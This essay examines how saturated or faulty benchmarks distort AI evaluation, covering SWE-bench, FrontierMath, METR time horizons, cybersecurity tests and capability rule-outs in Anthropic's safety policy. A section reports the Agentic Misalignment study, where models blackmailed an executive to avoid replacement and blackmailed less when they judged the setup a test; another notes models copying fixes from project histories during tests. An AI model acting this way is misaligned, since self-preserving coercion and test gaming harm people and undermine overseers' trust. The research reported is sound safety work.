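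An unknown ceiling also makes any calculation based on the score unreliable. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* converted SWE-bench Verified scores into 50% time horizons, getting 6 hours for Opus 4.6's 80.8% and 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview's 93.9%. The commenter had never published the method because scores seemed certain to level off well below 100%, at a point nobody knew, so the horizons "could really be anything". If the ceiling for Opus 4.6 was 83.6%, its 80.8% was nearly 97% of the highest score it could have achieved, and the 6-hour estimate was far too low.

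### SWE-bench Pro is broken in both directions

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five to a task, counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark, or roughly 220 tasks, is broken.

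The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, passing the 70% that remains after subtracting the 30% of tasks judged broken. Part of the explanation is that "broken" includes tasks whose tests are too weak, which raise scores by letting incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. The other 180 broken tasks have faults such as overly strict tests or misleading instructions. If no model could pass those 180, the ceiling would be 75.4%. A model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least 36 of them.

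A day after OpenAI announced the switch to SWE-Bench Pro, another LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Claude. Many of the tests barely checked the feature the task asked for. One task was to let people register without an email address, yet both of its tests supplied one. In another, the original programmers had written an "is not one of" check that behaved like "is one of", and solutions had to repeat the mistake to pass the tests. A commenter who had audited the whole benchmark estimated that 15% to 24% of its tasks were unsolvable, which implies a ceiling of 76% to 85%.

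Auditing a random sample of tasks is a better way to find weak tests than auditing only tasks that models failed. An audit of failed tasks, like OpenAI's of SWE-bench Verified, will find tests that reject good work but miss most of those that accept bad work. Correcting only the faults found this way would raise scores and leave the undeserved passes in place.

Models can also look up the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. When Epoch runs SWE-bench Verified, it blocks network access and deletes any project history from after the date of each problem, because that history contains the human fix.

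Anthropic's Opus 5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 score 79.2%, 80.0% and 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. They may be equally good at these tasks, or they may all have reached the test's ceiling.

Running the known correct solution is an easy way to catch some faulty tasks. Anthropic used a similar check on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a compiled copy. It excluded 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program scored below 0.9 on the hidden tests, and in the other 166 it counted only the tests that the original passed. This check removes unreliable tests, but it would not have caught the `get_annotation` problem, because the human fix uses that name and passes.

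### Correcting the answers

FrontierMath had even more errors. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI released a corrected version:

| | Before | Corrected | Removed | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
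| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. In Tier 4, it corrected or removed 19 of 50, or 38%, so the old ceiling would have been 62% if no model could get credit for a faulty problem. That assumption is safer here than for SWE-bench Verified, where a model can guess the name of a function. A model will rarely arrive at a wrong mathematical answer that matches a wrong key, though it could still get credit if the error was harmless or if it guessed what the question meant. GPT-6 Astra's score of 40 out of 41 on the corrected private set might not have been possible before the corrections.

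Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts, reports that the correction raised all scores and left the rankings broadly similar, as one would expect if the errors were spread evenly. If 38% of the problems are impossible, a model that could solve 90% of sound problems scores 56%, and one that could solve 50% scores 31%. The models stay in the right order, but the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 25.

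Individual errors can still favour some models over others. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two that Epoch fixed in January 2026. In one problem, a grader fault had denied credit for correct answers from GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2. The other problem had a faulty statement, so Epoch reran the corrected version with every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved it. The test has 48 problems, so the two fixes together raised GPT-5.2 Pro's score by about four percentage points, while most other models' scores did not change.

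On easy tests, errors in the answer key can hide a model's real mistakes. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove wrong labels and ambiguity (*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, 2025). They found that leading models still failed on simple tasks, including primary-school word problems, in patterns nobody had identified before. Before the revision, a reader could easily have blamed the last few percent of wrong answers on the test.

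Suppose the answer key is wrong for 20 of a test's 1,000 questions. A model that answers every question correctly scores 98%. Another makes 10 real mistakes on the other 980 questions and scores 97%. The scores are nearly equal, and the second model appears to make one and a half times as many errors as the first. But on the 980 sound questions, the first model makes no errors, while the second makes about one per hundred. Someone who wants to leave a model unsupervised needs to know this error rate, which the original score doesn't show.

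### New questions, same model

Correcting or revising a test can change every score without any change to the models. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and it scored 82%. Anthropic then applied the maintainers' latest fixes and raised the time limits to four hours, about four times the original. The model scored 92.1%, with more than half of its failures eliminated. GPT-5.4 gained less, rising from 68.3% to 75.3%. Because Anthropic changed the tasks and the time limits together, the results don't show how much of the gain came from each.

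In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions from AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, and most models scored lower on the new version, 1.1. The company attributes the drop to the change in questions. If a model always answers a share *r* of the questions correctly, removing them changes its accuracy from *A* to (A − r) / (1 − r). With r = 40%, a model at 85% drops to 75%, while one at 70% drops to 50%, losing twice as many points.

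Claude Fable 5.1 didn't follow this pattern. Its accuracy rose from 67.2% in September to 68% on the new version. Removing questions that were easier for Fable than the rest would have lowered its accuracy, so either the removed questions were no easier for it, or something else about the test changed.

A chart that joined old and new scores would therefore show most models getting worse in October. Artificial Analysis avoids this by publishing both versions' scores for the same models side by side. It also compares results on public and private questions, which is a useful check for memorization. Across 86 models, net scores were on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, so publishing the questions doesn't seem to have raised scores.

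### When the hard tasks run out

Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a skilled person 16 hours or more, and its results page has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR therefore reported the 50% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs tasks a model fails, as well as tasks it can do, to estimate the model's horizon precisely. Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and its estimated horizon was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

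With only five long tasks, even a model that solved them all could have a failure rate of up to 45% on such tasks under the zero-failure limit. Its horizon could therefore be anything from a little above 16 hours to hundreds of hours.

METR reports a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview because its estimate came out beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. The interval starts at 8.5 hours, so a true horizon of 10 hours is compatible with the data. The result is good evidence that the model can do many tasks that take a person most of a working day, but weak evidence that it has a longer horizon than Opus 4.6, since the two intervals overlap almost completely.

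The result also shouldn't go into a trend line as 16 hours, because that would make progress look slower than it was if the true figure is 50. The interval is too wide to estimate pace well. If horizons double every four months, the range from 8.5 to 55 hours covers about eleven months of progress.

Faulty tasks also limit what METR can measure. METR says it doesn't report the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time because this would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. If 2% of the short tasks were impossible, even a perfect model could not reach 99% on them.

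METR has since added harder tasks. On 20 November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that the new tasks are far longer and more open-ended than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

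If those accounts are right, the old 16-hour limit hid real progress. But the longer tasks add a new uncertainty because their lengths are estimates, since paying several experts to spend weeks on one task is expensive. Any error in the estimated human time produces a corresponding error in the model's horizon.

At least one of the new tasks has a floor effect instead. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful.

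## What a near-ceiling result shows and what a large effect shows

A score of 96% supports different conclusions depending on what the evaluators compare it with. The table shows four possible results for the company that gave its spreadsheet model a formula-checking tool. Each version makes 200 attempts, and the intervals treat the attempts as independent.

| | Without the tool | With the tool | Difference (95% interval) | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
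|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score, no comparison | not run | 192 / 200 (96%) | – | – |
| Both scores near the ceiling | 190 / 200 (95%) | 192 / 200 (96%) | 1 point (−3 to 5) | 1.3 (0.5 to 3.3) |
| Low score to near the ceiling | 40 / 200 (20%) | 192 / 200 (96%) | 76 points (70 to 82) | 96 (44 to 211) |
| Large difference in mid-range | 70 / 200 (35%) | 130 / 200 (65%) | 30 points (21 to 39) | 3.4 (2.3 to 5.2) |

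Even with no comparison, the 96% may be all that a customer with similar spreadsheets needs to know. But ten thousand more attempts with the tool wouldn't show whether it contributed anything.

When the score goes from 95% to 96%, the tool makes little difference on these tasks. The difference is not statistically significant, but the tool may still be a good one, because the data are compatible with an odds ratio of 3.3. A tool that strong would raise the success rate on a harder task from 50% to 77%.

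A rise from 20% to 96% clearly shows that the tool matters, but it may understate how much, because the score could not have risen by more than 80 points. If all eight remaining failures came from broken tasks, the tool solved every task that could be solved, and a much better tool would also have scored 96%.

The rise from 35% to 65% is smaller, but it is a better guide to the tool's strength. Both scores had room to move in either direction, so a better or worse tool would have had a visibly different final score.

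### Two models on three cybersecurity tests

Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview on three cybersecurity tests. Cybench is a set of puzzles from security competitions. In CyberGym, a model has to reproduce a known vulnerability in real open-source software from a short description. The third test measures whether a model can build a working attack from known faults in Firefox 147, which were fixed in the next version.

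| Test | Cases per model | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35 tasks, 30 or 10 attempts each | 100% | 100% | 0 points | – |
| CyberGym | 1,507 tasks, one attempt each | 67% | 83% | 16 points | 2.4 |
| Firefox, partial or full success | 250 attempts | 15.2% | 84.0% | 68.8 points | 29 |
| Firefox, full success | 250 attempts | 0.8% | 72.4% | 71.6 points | 325 |

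Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both score 100% on Cybench. The tie is real, but Anthropic has published two different 100% results for Opus 4.6, and one of them is not comparable to Mythos Preview's. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the 100% is a pass@30, the share of tasks solved at least once in 30 attempts, and the average pass@1 is 93%. Mythos Preview's 100% is a pass@1, since it solved all 35 tasks on all ten attempts.

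Comparing the 93% with Mythos Preview's 100% would suggest a gain of seven points, which is also wrong. By April, Anthropic had found that its grader had marked some correct submissions as failures, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. *Section 3*, a summary of the card's cybersecurity part, gives the corrected pass@1 for Opus 4.6 as 1.00. The number of tasks had also fallen, from 37 of the benchmark's 40 to 35. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 79% to 89% between the two documents, although the model had not changed. Near the ceiling, a grading fault can easily change a score by more than the difference between two models.

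A figure of 1.00 could be anything from 99.5% up, so Opus 4.6 failed at most five of its 1,050 attempts. If it succeeded on exactly 99.5%, Mythos Preview would score 99.8% with 2.4 times the odds of success, as on CyberGym, and 99.98% with 29 times the odds, as on the Firefox test. All of these round to 1.00, so Cybench could not have distinguished a modest improvement from a large one.

Neither model's CyberGym score is close to 0% or 100%, and the 16-point gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is about ten standard errors. But the size of the gap is less certain than the standard error suggests. About a week after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic changed the test software to bring out more of Opus 4.6's ability. This raised its score from 66.6% to 73.8%, an increase of nearly half the original gap. Mythos Preview still leads by about nine points, and a rerun might raise its 83% too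 if that score came from the older settings.

Measuring a looser outcome can also bring results closer to the ceiling. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that Claude Opus 4.8 reproduced the described vulnerability in 78.1% of CyberGym tasks and caused a crash of some kind in 95.7%. A better model could gain up to 21.9 points on the stricter outcome but only 4.3 on the looser one.

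The headline rates of 15.2% and 84.0% on the Firefox test combine full and partial successes. Anthropic gave full credit for a working attack and half credit for partial control of the program. *Firefox 147*, from the same set of summaries, lists the two separately. Opus 4.6 fully succeeded in 2 of 250 attempts (0.8%). *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 181 full successes and 29 partial ones for Mythos Preview, which together make up the 84.0%.

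The 15.2% figure for Opus 4.6 is less certain. The summaries give Claude Sonnet 4.6 a rate of 4.4%, which would be 11 attempts, but Anthropic later counted 22 partial successes for that model. Anthropic may have rerun the test, or the chart may have counted each partial success as half a success for the older models. If the chart did count them as half, Opus 4.6 had at least partial success in 29.6% of attempts, and the gap is 54 points instead of 69, which is still very large.

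Almost every successful run by Mythos Preview relied on the same two faults. When Anthropic removed them from the test, the model's rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. Its rate of partial or full success barely changed, from 84.0% to 85.2%, so a reader who saw only that combined rate would have missed the drop. Because the successful runs relied on the same two faults, the 250 attempts also provide far less independent evidence than 250 different problems would. A model that learns to exploit those faults improves on most attempts at once, so the larger odds ratio on Firefox doesn't show that models improved more at attacking software than at finding vulnerabilities.

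The Firefox test may soon have the same problem as Cybench. Claude Mythos 5 produced a full working attack in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), so a better model could score at most 11.6 percentage points higher.

### A blackmail rate of 96%

The difference between a level and an effect matters just as much when the behaviour is harmful. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, put AI models in charge of email at an invented company. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 of 100 runs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so at the same rate.

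Taken by itself, the 96% rate shows that Opus 4 could choose blackmail without being instructed to, and that it did so consistently in this scenario. It is not an estimate of how often the model blackmails people. The 95% interval of 90% to 98% covers only further runs of the same scenario, which the researchers had built to provoke such behaviour. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model few options besides failure and harm, and that putting so many important facts close together may have drawn its attention to the affair as something to use. They knew of no such behaviour in real use.

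The control condition supports a stronger conclusion. Every model in the study behaved safely when it faced no threat of replacement and its goal did not conflict with the company's. The researchers chose which runs included the threat and the conflict, so those features explain the difference, rather than a general tendency of the models to blackmail people. In other versions, the threat of replacement alone produced some blackmail.

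The rate rose from about zero to 96%, so greater pressure could have raised it by only four more points. The experiment is therefore a poor measure of how strongly the pressure acted. The tie between Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash is also weak evidence that the two are equally prone to blackmail, since their rates might differ in a milder scenario.

In another version, the researchers told Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real situation. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it said it was being tested. The overall rate across these two groups must therefore lie between 6.5% and 55.1%, far below 96%. If nothing else in the scenario differed, adding the instruction greatly reduced blackmail.

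The researchers did not assign the belief that the situation is real, so the other gap, of 48.6 points, may not be an effect of that belief. The model stated the belief and made the decision in the same run, and something earlier in its reasoning could have influenced both.

An invented example shows how large a gap can arise this way. Suppose that in 500 of 1,000 runs, the model's reasoning starts with the urgency of the shutdown. Of these runs, 90% include a later statement that the situation is real, and 60% end in blackmail. In the other 500, the reasoning starts with how contrived the emails look, and 20% include that statement and 5% end in blackmail. Suppose also that within each group, the blackmail rate is the same with or without the statement.

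| | Runs | Blackmail | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states that the situation is real | 450 + 100 = 550 | 270 + 5 = 275 | 50% |
| Model states that it is a test | 50 + 400 = 450 | 30 + 20 = 50 | 11% |

The gap in this example is 39 points even though the belief has no effect. The influence could also run the other way, if a model that is about to refuse tends to describe the situation as a test. And a model's statement about its beliefs may be inaccurate.

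The 55.1% and 6.5% figures are still a good reason for concern, because they are what we would expect if models behave better when they detect a test. To find out whether models do this, researchers have to change a model's belief that it is being tested. Anthropic has since tried this with Opus 4.6 by inhibiting the model's internal representations of being in an evaluation, and its tests included agentic misalignment scenarios. This lets researchers compare conditions they set themselves, although inhibiting part of a model's internal activity may affect more than that belief.

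### A null result near the floor

Low scores can also hide an effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. The researchers assigned 77 to work with AI models and the internet, and 76 with the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted laboratory tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

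The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI help did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So the data are compatible with AI help cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

A headline such as "AI gives novices no help in the lab" would claim much more than this result supports. With so few completions, the trial had little chance of detecting even a substantial benefit. If AI help had truly doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference about three times in ten. With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant difference.

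Requiring three tasks pushed the completion rate towards the floor, much as requiring five successes in a row lowered the spreadsheet model's score. Cell culture was the individual task with rates nearest the middle of the scale, with 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeding. The 13.5-point difference just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference, but this comparison is less protected against bias because attendance came after random assignment.

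Hong and colleagues also recorded how far people got. The AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. To use more of this evidence, they fitted a Bayesian model to all five laboratory tasks in the study, including two outside the core sequence. It estimates that AI help multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence itself, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. (That 2.62 appears as the upper limit of two different intervals is a coincidence.)

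This analysis gives an 85.5% probability that AI help raises success on a typical task, whereas the main result points the opposite way, at 5.2% with AI help against 6.6% without. The analysis is far from proof, because the researchers chose it after seeing that completion rates were low, and its interval still includes no effect and some harm.

The trial provides evidence against a very large effect. If AI help had made novices five times as likely to finish, the AI group would probably have had around 25 completions instead of four. This evidence applies to the models of summer 2025 and to people with four hours of training in using them. Participants often struggled to get correct, task-specific answers, particularly on the molecular cloning task, and users with better models or more practice might succeed more often.

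Very low success rates can show a difference between models when there are enough cases. Anthropic runs its models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and grades the worst crash on five levels of severity. According to Carlini and colleagues, Opus 4.6 never reached the highest level, while Mythos Preview reached it on ten separate programs (about 0.14%). If the models were equally good, so that each of the ten successes was equally likely to come from either, the chance of all ten coming from Mythos Preview would be 1 in 1,024.

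### Interactions that depend on the scale

Suppose a hint raises a weaker model's success rate from 50% to 73%, and a stronger model's from 95% to 98%. It looks as though the stronger model makes less use of hints. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the size of one effect depends on something else, here the model. But whether there is an interaction in this example, and in which direction, depends on the measure. (The figures use the unrounded rates of 73.1% and 98.1%.)

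| Measure of the hint's effect | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 23 | 3 |
| Gain in log-odds | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reduction in failures | 46% | 62% |

The weaker model gains more percentage points, both models gain equally in log-odds, and the stronger model eliminates a larger share of its failures.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, made the general argument about psychology experiments. Researchers use test scores to study things they can't observe directly, such as the strength of a memory, and they can safely assume only that a stronger memory gives a higher score. They can therefore stretch some parts of the score scale and compress others, and the new scores will be as legitimate a measure of memory as the originals if they stay in the same order. If some rescaling of this kind removes an interaction, the interaction isn't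 good evidence about memory itself. Converting the scores to log-odds removes the hint's interaction.

Other interactions remain under any change of scale that preserves the order of the scores. If a hint helps one model and harms another, no such change can make the two effects equal. The same is true if the hint raises one model from 40% to 80% and another from 60% to 70%, because the second rise lies within the range of the first and so stays smaller on any such scale.

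Wagenmakers and colleagues (2012), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, checked whether psychologists were aware of this point. They looked at citations, textbooks and a year of articles in one journal, and sent a questionnaire to students and staff. They concluded that most experimental psychologists were still unaware of it. Some have since applied it. *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep*, a study of sleep and memory that cites both papers, advises caution about such interactions in the proportion of items recalled, even when they are statistically significant.

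A floor can also hide a real interaction. *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning* examines whether people forget material more slowly if they have practised it more. After a week, 9 of the 20 people who had practised only twice scored zero. The paper acknowledges that this may have hidden faster forgetting in that group.

The same caution applies to the three cybersecurity tests. Mythos Preview gained 16 points over Opus 4.6 on CyberGym and none on Cybench, where Opus 4.6's score left little or no room for improvement. The difference is therefore no reason to think that Mythos Preview improved on real software but not on competition puzzles.

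One good reply to Loftus is that people often care about points. If a company runs 1,000 tasks a day on each model, the hint produces about 231 extra solutions a day from the weaker model and 31 from the stronger one. If every hint costs the same, the company should buy hints for the weaker model first, whatever the log-odds are. Loftus's argument doesn't affect that decision, because the company only needs solved tasks, but it does affect the claim that stronger models make less use of hints. Equal gains in log-odds don't settle that claim either, since they mean equal gains in ability only if the logistic curve is the right one.

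A practical check is whether the interaction keeps its direction on all the usual scales. In OpenAI's office-task test, the confirmation policy reduced bad outcomes more for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-6 Astra as a share of each model's bad outcomes, in percentage points (10.8 against 0.4), and in log-odds (0.98 against 0.13). One could still invent a scale on which the two effects are equal, but on that scale a drop from 3.4% to 3.0% would have to be as large as a drop from 18.8% to 8.0%.

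## Saturated tests in safety decisions

AI developers also use test scores to decide whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as helping to make a biological weapon or taking over the work of AI researchers. Developers rule out a capability when they conclude from test results that a model lacks it at a stated level. Only a low score can support that conclusion, so these tests become less useful as models improve.

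### Why passing and failing carry different weight

A rule-out test consists of tasks that any model with the dangerous capability should be able to do. Failing them is evidence that a model lacks the capability, but a model that passes may or may not have it. More tasks of the same difficulty won't settle the question, just as watching someone swim single lengths of a pool won't show whether they can swim the English Channel.

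Suppose evaluators think a model is equally likely to have or lack a capability, and that a model with the capability would fail the test only 2% of the time.

| Test result | Calculation | Chance that the model has the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Fails, when 60% of models without the capability fail | 2 / (2 + 60) | 3% |
| Passes, when 40% of models without it pass | 98 / (98 + 40) | 71% |
| Passes, when 95% of models without it pass | 98 / (98 + 95) | 51% |

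In the last row, nearly every model passes the test. Evaluators can no longer argue that a model that passes is too weak to be dangerous, but they haven't shown that it is dangerous, and they don't know how much harder a test it could pass.

The 3% in the first row holds only if a capable model rarely fails the test. If poor prompts or tools made it fail 30% of the time, there would still be a 33% chance that a model that failed has the capability. The scaffold, meaning the software around the model, can matter a great deal. When Anthropic tested how much Claude Opus 4.6 could speed up low-level code, the model's best result was 190-fold with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup represents about 8 hours of human work and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. By that estimate, the model's best result represented less than 8 hours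 of work with the standard scaffold and more than 40 with the experimental one.

To avoid underestimating a model, Anthropic tests versions without safety training, runs each automated research test 30 times and usually reports the best score. If the best of 30 runs falls short, that is stronger evidence that the model can't do the task than a low average would be. But a high best score doesn't show that the model is reliable.

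Faulty tasks can also keep a capable model's score below a threshold. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 of 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified (47%), just under Anthropic's threshold of 50%. If only three of the problems were impossible, the model solved more than half of the other 42.

A rule-out works best when the score is far from the threshold. In another of Anthropic's trials, people used Opus 4.6 to help write laboratory protocols for a virus. The protocols averaged 6.6 critical failures, well above the threshold. Anthropic would have stopped treating the result as reassuring if the average had fallen to 1.8.

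### The research tests that Anthropic outgrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. When the company released Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, the policy required it to determine whether each new model had crossed certain capability thresholds. One threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company had built a set of research tasks to rule out this ability. The table compares Opus 4.6's results with those Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5 four months later.

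| Research test | Threshold | Opus 4.6 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code, best run | 100× | 190× | 431× |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model, average | 4× | 31× | 70× |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot, best score | 12 | 21 | 30 |
| Forecasting error, hard version (lower is better) | 5.3 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests passed | 90% | 66% | 85% |

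(Both training speedups come from a rerun in June, after Anthropic found that earlier runs had used different types of processor.)

In February, Anthropic called most of these tests saturated, meaning that Opus 4.6 had passed most of the thresholds, so the tests no longer helped to rule anything out. The term did not refer to scores near a maximum, since a speedup has none, and the results still separate the two models. On a separate set of research tasks, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out AI R&D-4 and a higher score would need closer scrutiny. Opus 4.6 scored 0.612, and its predecessor had scored 0.604.

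Both models still fall short on the compiler test, a task Anthropic equates with 40 hours of human work. Falling short would rule out the capability only if every entry-level researcher could write such a compiler, and someone could presumably be a good researcher without that skill. Anthropic did not base its decision on this test.

### A survey of 16 staff

Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher after up to three months of improvements to its scaffold and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

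Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. Some of those answers looked inconsistent, such as saying that the model could replace a researcher but probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The system card reports a final result of 0 of 16.

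The follow-up was reasonable, but Anthropic contacted only those five, so the number of worrying answers could fall but not rise. A fairer check would also have questioned some of the other eleven.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the argument as Anthropic restated it in its February 2026 *Risk Report*, which assesses the overall risk from the company's models. METR objects most strongly to the answer options, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, the result would still have been 0 of 16, even though a 40% chance does not rule the outcome out. METR suggests adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

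METR treats the small sample as a minor problem, which seems right. Surveying 1,600 people would give a more precise estimate of what staff believe about the model, but those beliefs could still be wrong. METR is sceptical that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, especially with a model they have barely used. It also thinks the survey's wording may have encouraged reassuring answers, since the title named the safety level in question and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

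The *Risk Report* also contained a counting error. It stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five people contacted never directly answered that question. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. METR dropped this objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR (2026) recommends reading the original review, which covers the report as METR first received it.

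METR's objection to the reasoning would apply even if the survey were perfect. Showing that AI can't fully replace researchers doesn't rule out the danger that it could greatly speed up their research, for example by running and analysing all the experiments while people choose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated an important field of research. In a March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by the same model, METR (2026) was also somewhat reassured by weeks of public use without a major incident. Evidence from public use is useful, but it wasn't available when Anthropic decided to release Opus 4.6, and it doesn't exist for a model that the developer keeps private.

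### What replaced the tests

In late February, Anthropic adopted version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic explains in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that it must still say whether a model has crossed a threshold, but now puts more weight on an overall judgement of risk that includes its safeguards. It therefore uses the terms "rule-in" and "rule-out" less.

The thresholds changed too. Automated research now counts as dangerous if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress, for instance by doubling its pace. This is a much higher bar than replacing one entry-level researcher. A lower threshold covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to do serious damage if misaligned. Anthropic accepts that Mythos Preview and several earlier models meet this lower threshold, but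 argues on other grounds that the risk is very low.

Shapero (2026) reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* that the new policy also dropped Anthropic's commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace.

The most important evidence on whether Mythos Preview could automate research came from everyday use inside Anthropic. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final decision, judged that the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement.

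Anthropic ran another staff survey, this time with 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so within three months. Comparing these answers with the published 0 of 16 for Opus 4.6 would misleadingly suggest a sharp rise, because that figure came after follow-up questions, which Anthropic didn't ask this time. The fair comparison is with the original answers about Opus 4.6, which were 5 of 16 (31%), against 5 of 18 (28%) for a much more capable model. The surveys may have reached different kinds of staff, but the lack of any increase suggests that this question is a poor measure of capability.

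Anthropic also introduced a measure of how fast its models were improving, based on Epoch's method of combining benchmarks. It was partly a new rule-out test, because if progress hadn't accelerated, AI couldn't have accelerated it. But the first time Anthropic used the measure, progress had accelerated by a factor of between about 1.9 and 4.3, so the test could not rule out AI as a cause.

The company gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused a doubling:

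- The people behind the identifiable advances said that they had made them without significant help from AI.
- Any AI contribution to Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models, so the trend could not show what Mythos Preview itself would contribute.
- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but faster work by individuals doesn't speed up research by the same factor, partly because testing ideas requires computing power.
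- Early claims of major research contributions by the model had turned out to be exaggerated.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic says it can't publish the details. The productivity argument, which starts from a fourfold gain, can be checked for consistency. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, that power is ln 2 / ln 40, or 0.19, and a fourfold gain multiplies the pace of progress by 4^0.19, or about 1.3. This is well below a doubling, but the calculation depends on staff estimates, a kind of evidence METR distrusts.

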